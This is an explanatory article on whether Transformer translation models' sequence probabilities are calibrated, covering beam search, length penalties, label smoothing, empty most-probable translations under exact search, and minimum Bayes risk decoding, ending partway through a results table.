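# Calibration of Transformer translation models: is beam-search probability a reliable sign of translation quality?

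## How a translation model scores a sentence, and what calibration means

Neural machine translation, which replaced older statistical methods in the mid-2010s, uses a single neural network trained on large collections of sentences paired with human translations. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design that most translation systems have used since. The network computes a probability for each translation, which software can show to users or pass to other programs. Users may read this probability as confidence, taking 0.9 to mean that the translation is very likely right and 0.1 that it is very likely wrong. Whether they can rely on this reading depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely the probabilities it assigns match the frequencies people then observe.

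Much of the research on this question used Transformers trained only for translation. Large language models, which generate text of every kind, now do a good deal of translation too. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to shrink such models so that they translate within tight limits on memory and time. Both kinds of system produce text one piece at a time with a probability for each piece, so a sentence's score is calculated the same way.

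### From tokens to sequence probability

The pieces are tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Byte pair encoding, a common way to build the list of tokens, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until the list reaches a chosen size. A frequent word usually ends up as one token and a rare surname as several. Vaswani and colleagues used about 37,000 tokens for English–German and 32,000 for English–French.

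A translation Transformer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, one for each source token, and each vector carries information about the whole sentence. The decoder then generates the translation from left to right. At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and the tokens generated so far to compute a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The system picks a token, adds it to the translation and repeats the step until it picks an end-of-sequence token.

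The probability of the whole output is the product of these steps. For a source sentence $x$ and an output of $J$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_J$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x)$$

This is the sequence probability. The last token $y_J$ is the end-of-sequence token, so the product includes the probability of stopping there. Stahlberg's (2019) survey *Neural Machine Translation* gives this formula for every neural translation model of the time, despite their different internals. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of dozens of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store.

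### Beam search

The formula scores a translation that already exists. Finding a good translation is a separate problem, and it is hard because no program can score every possible output. Stahlberg points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible outputs of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Beam search instead builds the translation token by token and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step. The number it keeps is the beam size.

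This example uses the French phrase *Bien sûr*, a beam size of 2, and invented probabilities. The end-of-sequence token follows with probability 1, so the example needs only two steps.

| First token | Probability | Second token | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | thing | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Sure | 0.5 | enough | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Of | 0.4 | course | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Well | 0.1 | (dropped after step one) | – | – |

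After the first step, the search keeps "Sure" and "Of" and drops "Well". It then extends both with every token in the vocabulary, multiplies the probabilities, and again keeps the best two results, "Of course" at 0.38 and "Sure thing" at 0.25. The output is "Of course". Greedy search, which is beam search with a beam size of 1, would have kept only "Sure" at the first step and ended with "Sure thing".

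Dropping "Well" was safe here because adding tokens can't raise a sequence's probability, so nothing that begins with "Well" can end above 0.1. But if the probabilities of the three first tokens had been 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the dropped one might have led to the most probable translation, and the search would have missed it. Beam search therefore doesn't always return the output with the highest sequence probability, and its output can even score lower than the greedy result. Vaswani and colleagues used a beam size of 4. Google's 2016 production system typically kept 8 to 12 candidates, and cutting that to 4 or 2 did little harm.

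### Why the product is not a chance of being right

Suppose a model gives each token of a translation a probability of 0.9. A 20-token translation then has a sequence probability of $0.9^{20}$, or about 0.12, and a 40-token translation has one of about 0.015. If these were the chances of each translation being right, both would probably be wrong, and the longer one would be about one-eighth as likely to be right as the shorter one, even though the model gave every token in both the same probability.

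When a model gives a token a probability of 0.9, the remaining 0.1 mostly reflects other acceptable wordings rather than the chance of a mistake. For example, when the model gives "Of" a probability of 0.4, most of the rest goes to "Sure", which can also begin a good translation. The product of the token probabilities would be a fair estimate of the chance that a sentence has no errors if each probability were the chance that its token was correct and mistakes were independent. A 40-token sentence with a probability of 0.9 for each token would then be free of errors only 1.5% of the time.

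The length effect also distorts the search. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) explains that plain beam search favours short outputs because every added token adds a negative log-probability. Stahlberg illustrates this with an example that goes back to Murray and Chiang, in which the source is "Her husband is a former Tory councillor." Greedy search produces a German sentence that mentions the Tories. A wider beam finds a shorter sentence, "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat", which omits the party and has a higher sequence probability.

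The usual remedy is to average. The length-normalised log-probability divides the logarithm of the sequence probability by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{J}$$

For tokens at 0.9 it equals $\log 0.9$, about −0.105, whether the sentence has 20 tokens or 40. Google's engineers started with this and found that a milder correction worked better. In the version they settled on, the log-probability is divided by

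$$lp(y) = \frac{(5 + J)^{\alpha}}{(5 + 1)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. On an English–French development set, length correction alone raised translation quality on the automatic measure BLEU from 30.3 to as much as 31.2. Vaswani and colleagues took over this kind of penalty with $\alpha = 0.6$. At that setting the 20-token sentence scores about −0.90 and the 40-token one about −1.26, so the longer sentence still comes out behind. A score taken from a beam search therefore means little until one knows which correction produced it. The default settings in fairseq's *sequence_generator.py*, the search code of a popular open-source toolkit, apply the full average, and a user who takes the result for the logarithm of a sequence probability will be far off.

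Averaging has a drawback too: a serious mistake lowers the score less in a longer sentence. If a 20-token translation has 19 tokens at probability 0.95 and one, say a wrong name, at 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to about 0.76 per token, just as if the model had been mildly uncertain throughout. With the same bad token in a 40-token translation and the other 39 tokens at 0.95, the figure rises to 0.85.

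### Calibration and ranking ability

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, supplied the definition that most later work on neural networks uses. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In general, for a prediction $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$ and a true answer $Y$, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

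Researchers call a model overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. Guo and colleagues studied image and document classifiers and found that, on a set of images, a small network of an older design was close to calibrated, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but clearly overconfident.

Ranking ability is separate from calibration. It is how well a score places better translations above worse ones, regardless of its numerical values. Suppose a system gives three groups of translations scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and people judge 30%, 20% and 10% of them right, respectively. The system ranks the groups perfectly but is badly calibrated, because every score is 60 percentage points too high. If another system gives every translation a score of 0.2 and 20% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for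 deciding which translation to check first.

The first fault is also easier to repair. A lookup table that replaces 0.9 with 0.3, 0.8 with 0.2 and 0.7 with 0.1 corrects the first system's scores. Such a table would not help the second system, because its scores carry no information about which translations are good.

To put a number on miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. A plot of the second against the first is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model lies on its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one figure:

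$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is one of $M$ bins, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. For example, a model might predict 1,000 tokens that fall into two bins. The first bin has 600 tokens with an average confidence of 0.95, and 540 are right, so the accuracy is 0.90 and the gap is 0.05. The second has 400 tokens with an average confidence of 0.60, and 200 are right, so the accuracy is 0.50 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

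ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. If 280 of the 400 less certain tokens had been right, the model would have been underconfident on them, but the ECE would still have been 0.07. A bin with many easy tokens, such as commas and articles, can also outweigh a small bin where the errors matter. The usual version covers only the token with the highest probability, though a weighted variant for translation removes this restriction. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 study of image classifiers, therefore checked its results against several versions of ECE and two other measures of probabilistic predictions, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. ECE has nevertheless remained standard, and *VOLTA* (2026) still treats it and the reliability diagram as the usual tools for assessing calibration.

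### What counts as a correct translation

Measuring calibration requires judging whether each prediction is correct. This is easy enough for a photograph of a cat, but it is the weakest point in measuring calibration for translation. *Bien sûr* can become "Of course", "Sure thing" or "Certainly", and a sentence of ordinary length has far more good versions. Test sets usually contain only one of them, the reference translation, written by a human translator. If a system writes "Certainly" where the reference has "Of course", an exact comparison gives it no credit, just as it would for nonsense.

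A sentence can have several correct translations, which affects what calibration means. If 38% of translators would write "Of course", then 0.38 is a calibrated probability that the output matches the reference, even though the translation is right almost every time. A low sequence probability may therefore mean that the probability is split between correct wordings. A measured gap between confidence and accuracy may also be due partly to the references, because some correct translations are counted as wrong when the reference uses other words.

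Calibration is easier to measure on single tokens under teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the reference's preceding tokens instead of its own, as it normally does in training. If the reference begins "Of course", for example, the model is given "Of" and is correct if its most probable next token is "course". Each prediction can then be marked right or wrong, although the first token is still a free choice between good alternatives. In real use, the model has no reference and must continue from its own mistakes, so a low ECE under teacher forcing is only indirect evidence about the translations people read.

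The other way is to score whole translations on a scale. BLEU, invented at IBM in 2001, counts how many runs of one to four words the output shares with the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. It is quick and reproducible, but fully subject to the single-reference problem. Learned metrics such as COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, usually from the source, the output and a reference, and they penalise paraphrases less. Some versions predict quality without a reference, which is called quality estimation.

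Human ratings measure translation quality more reliably than automatic metrics do. In direct assessment, raters give each translation a score, typically from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), trained annotators mark each error and label its type and severity, and a formula converts these labels into a score. Kocmi (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the field's main annual competition used MQM for two language pairs. For the rest, professionals used Error Span Annotation, in which they mark faulty passages and also give an overall score. Automatic metrics remain in use because human rating is slow and expensive, but Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that a ranking by metrics may favour systems that already use quality estimation to pick their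 outputs.

When translation quality is graded on a scale, researchers generally report correlations. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation does the same with their ranks, so it depends only on order. Neither measures calibration. In the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and success rates of 30%, 20% and 10%, both correlations are 1 even though every score is 0.6 higher than its success rate.

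### How label smoothing changes the score

Training choices also shift the probabilities, and label smoothing matters particularly for translation. Ordinary training pushes the model to give the correct next token a probability of 1. Label smoothing moves a little of that target to the other tokens. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and smoothing strength $\alpha$ (unrelated to the length penalty's $\alpha$), the target is $1 - \alpha + \alpha/V$ for the correct token and $\alpha/V$ for each other token. At the common setting of 0.1, the model learns to give the correct token a probability of about 0.9 even where only one token is possible.

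Vaswani and colleagues used label smoothing because it improved translations. On their English–German development set, it raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the reference tokens, from 4.67 to 4.92. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained an English–German Transformer with and without smoothing and measured calibration as the ECE of next-token predictions under teacher forcing. Smoothing cut the ECE from 0.056 to 0.019. Temperature scaling, which here meant dividing the unsmoothed model's raw scores by 1.13, cut it to 0.018. It did not bring the same gain in BLEU, so better calibration can explain only part of how smoothing improves translation.

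The result is different for whole sentences, where label smoothing makes the model's probabilities far too low. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, calculated that smoothing at 0.1 subtracts roughly 0.105 from the log-probability for every token, since $\log 0.9 \approx -0.105$. Even when no token is in doubt, a fully trained model would therefore give a 20-token sentence a probability of about 12%. They also added up the probabilities of the 200 best beam-search outputs for each source sentence and compared the sum with how often the reference was among them. For English–German, the reference appeared 13.6% of the time, but the outputs' combined probability was 3.1% with smoothing and 9.7% without it. For English–French, the unsmoothed model was almost exactly calibrated, at 9.8% against 9.4%, while the smoothed model's probability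 was far too low, at 2.5% against 9.5%.

Liang and colleagues say that this contradicts the result of Müller and colleagues. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the groups measured different things. A shortfall of 2% per token barely affects a token-level ECE, but over 25 tokens it lowers the sequence probability by about 40%. Tokens can be well calibrated on average while sentence scores are wrong by a factor of three or four, so anyone who quotes a calibration result for a translation model should say whether it concerns tokens or sentences.

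### Four uses of the score

"Is the probability reliable?" has no single answer, because people use the score for at least four different jobs.

The most demanding way to interpret the model's score is as a literal probability, such as a 70% chance that the translation is right. This requires calibration at the level of whole sentences and an agreed meaning of "right". Neither a test of single tokens nor a correlation between scores and translation quality can establish sentence-level calibration.

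To compare translations of different sentences, a score needs to rank them by quality, but it doesn't need to be calibrated. For example, a translation agency with 10,000 machine-translated sentences and time to check 500 needs a score that puts the worst ones first. The ranking has to hold across sentences that differ in length, difficulty and number of good translations. Length normalisation addresses the differences in length, but not the other two.

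Candidate translations of one sentence share the same source, so its difficulty cannot distort a comparison of their scores. Beam search makes this comparison at every step. The German sentence that left out the Tories shows how it can go wrong. A strong correlation between score and quality over a whole test set is little evidence that the score can pick the better candidate, because a score might separate hard source sentences from easy ones very well and still be no help in choosing between two translations of the same sentence.

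The last job is to flag severe failures, such as an output unrelated to the source. For this, the score doesn't have to separate good translations from excellent ones, as long as severe failures score below some threshold and few acceptable translations do. Because severe failures are rare, flagging even a small share of acceptable translations can make most warnings false. If one translation in 1,000 is a severe failure, and the threshold catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest, about 22 of every 23 warnings will be false.

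## When the most probable translation is an empty one

In the statistical systems that came before neural translation, widening the beam slowed the search but usually improved the output, because translations with higher model scores tended to be better. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, showed that neural systems break this pattern. They varied the beam size for eight language pairs, using the University of Edinburgh's 2016 competition systems, which were recurrent networks, not Transformers. In almost every case, quality peaked at some beam size and then fell. The best size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to around 30 for English–Romanian. Length normalisation raised the peak for five of the eight pairs and moved it to a beam size of 30 to 50, but quality still fell beyond that.

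The main cause was that the outputs became shorter. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) points out that a wider beam is better at finding the short sentences that the product of word probabilities favours.

A wider beam changes neither the model nor the source sentence, so the decline in translation quality tests one use of the score, choosing between candidate translations of the same sentence. Past a certain beam size, the score is unreliable for this purpose.

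### What a perfect search finds

Beam search cannot show how far the decline goes, because even a wide beam may miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, therefore built a search that always finds it. The method first runs ordinary beam search and stores the log-probability of its output as a threshold. It then searches the possible outputs depth-first, extending one partial translation token by token until it ends before going back to try alternatives. It discards any partial translation that scores below the threshold, along with all its continuations, and raises the threshold to the score of any complete translation that exceeds it.

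The search can safely discard a partial translation that is no more probable than the most probable complete one found so far because, as in the *Bien sûr* example, adding tokens can't raise a sequence's probability. When no partial translations are left, that complete translation must be the most probable one overall. Beam search doesn't guarantee that it will find the most probable translation.

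Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search with a standard "base"-size Transformer on the 2,169 sentences of a 2015 English–German news test set.

| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Optimum missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty one, which contains only the end-of-sequence token. Beam search produced good translations only because it often failed to find the most probable one. Widening the beam to 100 made the search ten times slower, and it still failed to find the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

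The result held across different kinds of network. The most probable translation was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, highly tuned Transformer. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty.

### How one small probability beats many large ones

Suppose a model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.001 at the very first step, where it should be practically zero. Suppose also that a good translation has a probability of 0.75 for each of its tokens. For translations of 10 and 25 tokens, the products are

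$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056 \qquad\qquad 0.75^{25} \approx 0.00075$$

The 10-token translation is 56 times as probable as the empty one, but the 25-token translation is less probable than the empty one, even though the model gives each of its tokens a probability at least as high. Translations become less probable than the empty one at about 24 tokens, which is why the problem affects long sentences most.

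Beam search usually avoids this outcome by accident. With a beam size of 10, it keeps the empty translation after the first step only if the end-of-sequence token is among the ten most probable first tokens. A token with probability 0.001 rarely is, so the search usually drops the empty translation long before the product of the good translation's token probabilities falls to 0.001. A wider beam is more likely to keep the empty translation.

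Label smoothing sets a minimum for the small probability of an empty translation. With a smoothing strength of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the training target for each wrong token is about 0.000003. If each token has a probability of 0.75, a 45-token translation is less probable than that.

Stahlberg and Byrne next checked whether the empty output was an isolated fault that a simple rule could remove. They required every translation to be at least a quarter as long as its source. The searches covered only 73% of the test set because they are slow. Many of the outputs were then 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source, so the empty translation was the extreme case of a general bias towards short outputs.

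On the 48.3% of the test set used for this comparison, the most probable translations with exactly the same length as the beam-search outputs scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. Those with the same length as the reference scored 37.9. Most of the loss of quality from perfect search therefore comes from comparing outputs of different lengths. But at the beam-search length, finding more probable translations did not measurably improve quality.

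### Length penalties and word rewards

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens removes the advantage of the empty translation. In the example above, its average is log 0.001, or about −6.9, while the good translation's average is −0.29 at any length. A word reward works by addition: the system adds a fixed bonus $r$ for each token, so that the score becomes

$$\log P(y \mid x) + rJ$$

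Both corrections break the simple form of exact search, because extending a partial translation can now raise its score. Stahlberg and Byrne solved this for length normalisation by keeping a separate score to beat for each possible length. On the same 48.3% of the test set, normalisation raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU and brought the outputs to about the right length. Beam search with a beam size of 10 and no correction still scored slightly higher, at 37.0.

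The corrected score is harder to interpret as a sign of confidence than the original. With a reward of 0.3 per token, the 25-token translation's score rises from −7.19 to +0.31, which would correspond to a probability of 136%. The corrected score also depends on a setting that engineers chose because it improved translations at a particular beam size. Stahlberg and Byrne point out that these corrections have no justification in probability theory and often stop working at other beam sizes unless someone retunes them.

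The corrections also don't change the order of two candidates of equal length, so they can't help a system choose between a right and a wrong word, though they can stop it from leaving out half a sentence.

### Why the optimum is so poor

Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model, which they think fails to account for whether a translation carries over the whole meaning. They also report Murray and Chiang's argument that, when a model generates one token at a time, it is hard to estimate how much probability the first token should reserve for all the longer translations that could follow. Other researchers have blamed copied source sentences in the training data or miscalibrated token probabilities.

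Eikema and Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the most probable translation is a poor basis for judging a model. They trained Transformers to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence, drawing every token according to its probability. The distinct translations among the 1,000 covered an average of only 7% to 9% of the total probability for English and German news, and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For 46.7% of the English–German test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

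When probability is spread this thinly, being the most probable output means little. The beam-search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for fewer than half of the English and German test sentences. The empty translation was also rare, appearing for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once per 1,000 samples, so the 0.001 in the calculation above is a realistic order of magnitude. On text like the training data, the samples also matched the length of human translations fairly well, while beam-search outputs were mostly too short. Eikema and Aziz conclude that much of the problem comes from searching for the single most probable output, and that the model as a whole may be sound.

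Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that the most probable output is a bad translation, and not just an arbitrary good one, because of a little noise in the training data. If a sentence has 10,000 equally likely good translations, each can have a probability of at most 0.0001. If slightly more than one in 10,000 training examples has an empty translation, the empty output becomes the most probable one even for a model that has learned the data perfectly, although sampling from that model would almost never produce it.

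Their measurements fit this account. In a Chinese–English Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for 57.7% of sentences, and more often for longer ones. The probability of the empty output fell as sentences grew longer, but the probability of any single good translation fell much faster. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens. Nearly all of these were fluent and relevant as long as the length left room for a full sentence. In the thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be judged as a whole distribution, but looks for ways to make high-probability outputs useful.

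A third explanation involves the softmax function, which forces the probabilities of all possible next tokens to add up to 1. Two equally good translations can then get at most 0.5 each, the same probabilities a model would give if it were unsure which of the two was right. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for every token, so that several good continuations can all be close to 1. Their training method, SCONES, rewards a high probability for the reference token and penalises high probabilities for all others, with a factor $\alpha$ setting the weight of the penalty.

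They tested six translation directions, and the German ones show the effect on BLEU clearly:

| Model | German–English, beam size 4 | German–English, exact | English–German, beam size 4 | English–German, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 39.6 | 23.7 | 39.4 | 15.6 |
| SCONES, α = 0.2 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 | 37.2 |

Exact search ruined the softmax models' translations, even though these models had no label smoothing. It did little harm with SCONES at 0.2, and German–English quality stayed stable at beam sizes above 100. Both models learned from the same data, so noise in the data cannot by itself make the highest-scoring translation bad. The noise has this effect in combination with probabilities that must add up to 1, as Yoshida and colleagues also assume.

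In a more controlled test, Stahlberg and Kumar also generated artificial "English" translations of German sentences and varied how many different outputs a source could have. As this ambiguity grew, the softmax model's highest-scoring translations became much worse relative to its beam-search output, while SCONES at 0.2 lost far less.

However, SCONES gave the best ordinary translations with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1.0, and near 1.0 exact search failed about as badly as with the softmax. With the best values of $\alpha$, BLEU at a beam size of 4 rose in all six directions, including from 39.6 to 40.3 for German–English and from 26.9 to 28.9 for Lithuanian–English. English–German got slightly worse on BLEURT, a learned metric. A SCONES score is closer in meaning to "this is a valid translation" than a softmax score is, but the experiments measured only translation quality and search errors,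 not calibration.

### Choosing a less probable translation on purpose

If the single most probable output is unreliable but the distribution as a whole is informative, a system can choose its output by consensus. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding does this. The system draws $S$ sample translations $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$, compares each candidate $h$ with all of them using a similarity measure $u$, and returns the candidate with the highest average:

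$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u\bigl(y^{(s)}, h\bigr)$$

The samples serve as reference translations. An empty output scores badly, however probable it is, because it resembles none of the other samples. Choosing the most probable translation is a special case of the same rule, in which the similarity measure is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples and METEOR, an automatic metric that compares words. On news translated between English and German, MBR averaged 34.4 against 37.1 for beam search. On the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, MBR averaged 26.0 against 24.3. It did better than beam search when translating out of English and slightly worse when translating into English.

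Much stronger evidence came from Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, who used 1,000 samples, a larger Transformer and BLEURT as the similarity measure. Professional translators marked the errors in each output under the MQM scheme, so lower scores are better. These are the English–German results:

| Translation | Average log-probability | MQM error score |
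|---|---|---|
| Beam search, size 4 | −11.5 | 2.030 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 1.855 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | −24.4 | 1.661 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 0.388 |

Both BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search. The model typically gave the beam-search output a probability about 400,000 times that of the BLEURT v0.2 output (an average natural-log gap of 12.9), yet the translators found more errors in the beam-search output.

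One German sentence says that an outbreak came "mit Ansage", an idiom meaning that people could see it coming. Beam search translated this literally as "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which the model gave a log-probability of −2.82. It gave the human translation, "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", a log-probability of −18.1. Common words and literal phrasing get high probabilities even when they are wrong.

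Low probability is not a sign of quality either. For German–English, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 again had fewer errors than beam search (0.272 against 0.345), but the difference was not significant. The human translation was the least probable and scored worst, at 0.447, because it contained critical errors. With a smaller English–German model, the main result reversed, and translators rated beam search 4.31 and MBR 3.55 on a quality scale from 0 to 6. MBR needs mostly good samples, and a weaker model produces too many bad ones.

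The choice of metric also matters. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) applied MBR to beam-search candidates and found the largest BLEU gain with 10 candidates but the largest COMET gain with 3.

### Wide beams and language models

Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Salute the Classic*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained versions of the language model Llama 2 to translate German into English and revisited the problems Koehn and Knowles listed. With a beam size of 5, their model scored 41.6 BLEU and 83.9 COMET. When it picked tokens at random, strongly favoring probable ones, it scored 39.2 and 83.5. The researchers concluded that the beam-search problem may not apply to language models, but this comparison did not include wider beams.

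Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tested beam sizes of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on NLLB-200, a Transformer built for translation, and Tower+, a language model adapted to it. With NLLB-200, wider beams improved quality on average, and about half of the 124 target languages did best at 7. Many of the 2017 systems were also still improving at that size, so this result doesn't show that the decline has gone away. Hirak and colleagues stopped at 7 because earlier work had found very wide beams ineffective.

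Their results also show that, within this narrow range, larger gains in probability can come with smaller gains in quality. Increasing the beam size from 1 to 7 always raised the average probability of NLLB-200's outputs. For target languages with more text on the web, the wider beam raised probability less than it did for other languages, but improved quality more.

Other work from 2024 still found that results declined with wider beams, because more of the output was in the wrong language. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports this for German–French and Czech–German in a multilingual model, where it caused BLEU to fall sharply. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) describes a similar effect in Command R, a general language model, when users asked for an answer in a language other than that of the prompt.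 For languages outside the Indo-European family, the share of answers in the right language fell from 73.9% with greedy search to 65.6% with a beam size of 10. This shows that a large language model can also give high probability to a serious failure, though the test did not involve translation.

The closest evidence on the most probable output again comes from Yoshida and colleagues, who ran exact search on three 7-billion-parameter language models with 1,000 instructions each. With LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. The rate was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to respond to users. For these two, the empty responses were mostly to open-ended requests, as expected if having more good answers makes an empty optimum more likely. None of these studies ran exact search on a language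 model adapted to translation, so it is unknown how often such a model's most probable output would be empty.

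## An English–French model compared with ten human translators

Although a model's most probable translation is often bad, the rest of its distribution may be sound. To check, researchers need to compare the distribution with the range of translations people write, but most test sets contain only one translation per sentence. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) took 500 sentences from an English–French test set and 500 from an English–German one, and commissioned ten more translations of each sentence, each from a different translator.

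The models were convolutional networks, whose decoders predict each word from a fixed window of the words before it, while a Transformer can use all of them. The English–French model was trained on 35.5 million sentence pairs and was strong for its time. Three professional translators compared its output with human reference translations without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's version in 46.4% of cases and the human one in 42.0%. The English–German model was trained on 4.5 million pairs, and the translators preferred the human version 80% of the time.

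### Tests that need few human translations

If a model's distribution matches that of human translators, many simpler quantities must match too. A mismatch in any of them shows that the distributions differ, though a match in one is only weak evidence that they are the same.

In samples from the English–French model, words appeared about as often as in the references, except for extremely rare ones. Beam search overused common words and underused less common ones. To confirm this, Ott and colleagues chose ten words and replaced each occurrence in the training data with one of two variants, at a fixed rate. Samples from a model trained on the altered data reproduced the rate closely, while beam search overused the more common variant. Eikema and Aziz later ran similar checks on Transformers, including the frequencies of word pairs. In most cases, samples resembled the training data about as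 closely as human translations did, and beam-search outputs resembled it less.

Ott and colleagues conclude that the model is well calibrated at the token level. But a model could use every word the right number of times and still put many of them in the wrong places. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found other systems to be poorly calibrated at the token level.

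Set-level calibration tests the probabilities of whole sentences. For any set $S$ of translations, the total probability the model gives to the set should equal the rate at which human translations fall inside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{human}}}\bigl[\mathbb{1}\{y \in S\}\bigr] = p_{\text{model}}(S)$$

Ott and colleagues used the 200 outputs of a wide beam search as the set. Checking whether the set contains the reference for thousands of source sentences gives a frequency to compare with the set's combined probability. If the 200 outputs have a combined probability of 0.3 for each of 1,000 source sentences, the reference should be among them about 300 times. The researchers sorted the sentences into ten equal groups by combined probability, and this probability closely matched how often the set contained the reference, both on sentences held out from the training data and on the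 news test set.

This result supports reading the total probability of the model's 200 outputs only as the chance that one translator's exact wording is among them, not as the chance that a translation is right. The test doesn't check how the model divides that total among the 200. The English–German Transformers that Liang and colleagues tested in the same way gave their outputs too little probability, so the result doesn't hold for every Transformer.

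### Probability spread over too many translations

On held-out English–French sentences, 10,000 sampled translations covered an average of only 24.9% of the model's probability. Beam search found probable translations far more efficiently, covering 14.6% with a beam size of 5 and 22.4% with a beam size of 200.

Low coverage isn't a fault in itself. A sentence with thousands of good translations should have a widely spread distribution. To see whether the spread was excessive, Ott and colleagues took two translations of the same sentence, scored one against the other with BLEU, and averaged the result over many pairs:

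$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p,\; y' \sim p}\bigl[\mathrm{BLEU}(y, y')\bigr]$$

If the distributions match, two samples from the model should be as similar as two human translations. For English–French, the average similarity was 44.5 between human translations and 28.6 between samples. For English–German, it was 32.1 and 24.2. The model therefore spread its probability over translations that varied more than human translations do.

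The good set-level result is compatible with this. If the 200 beam-search outputs have the right total probability, so do all other translations combined, which account for more than three-quarters of the distribution. The model can still spread that remainder over far more varied sentences than people would write.

Comparing outputs with the ten new English–French translations showed that many of the extra sentences were poor:

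| | Beam size 5 | Beam size 200 | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability covered | 4.7% | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| BLEU of the most probable output, original reference | 41.4 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| BLEU of the most probable output, closest of ten translations | 70.2 | 61.0 | 64.1 |
| Average BLEU of all outputs, closest of ten translations | 65.7 | 56.4 | 39.1 |
| Human translations matched by at least one output | 1.9 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

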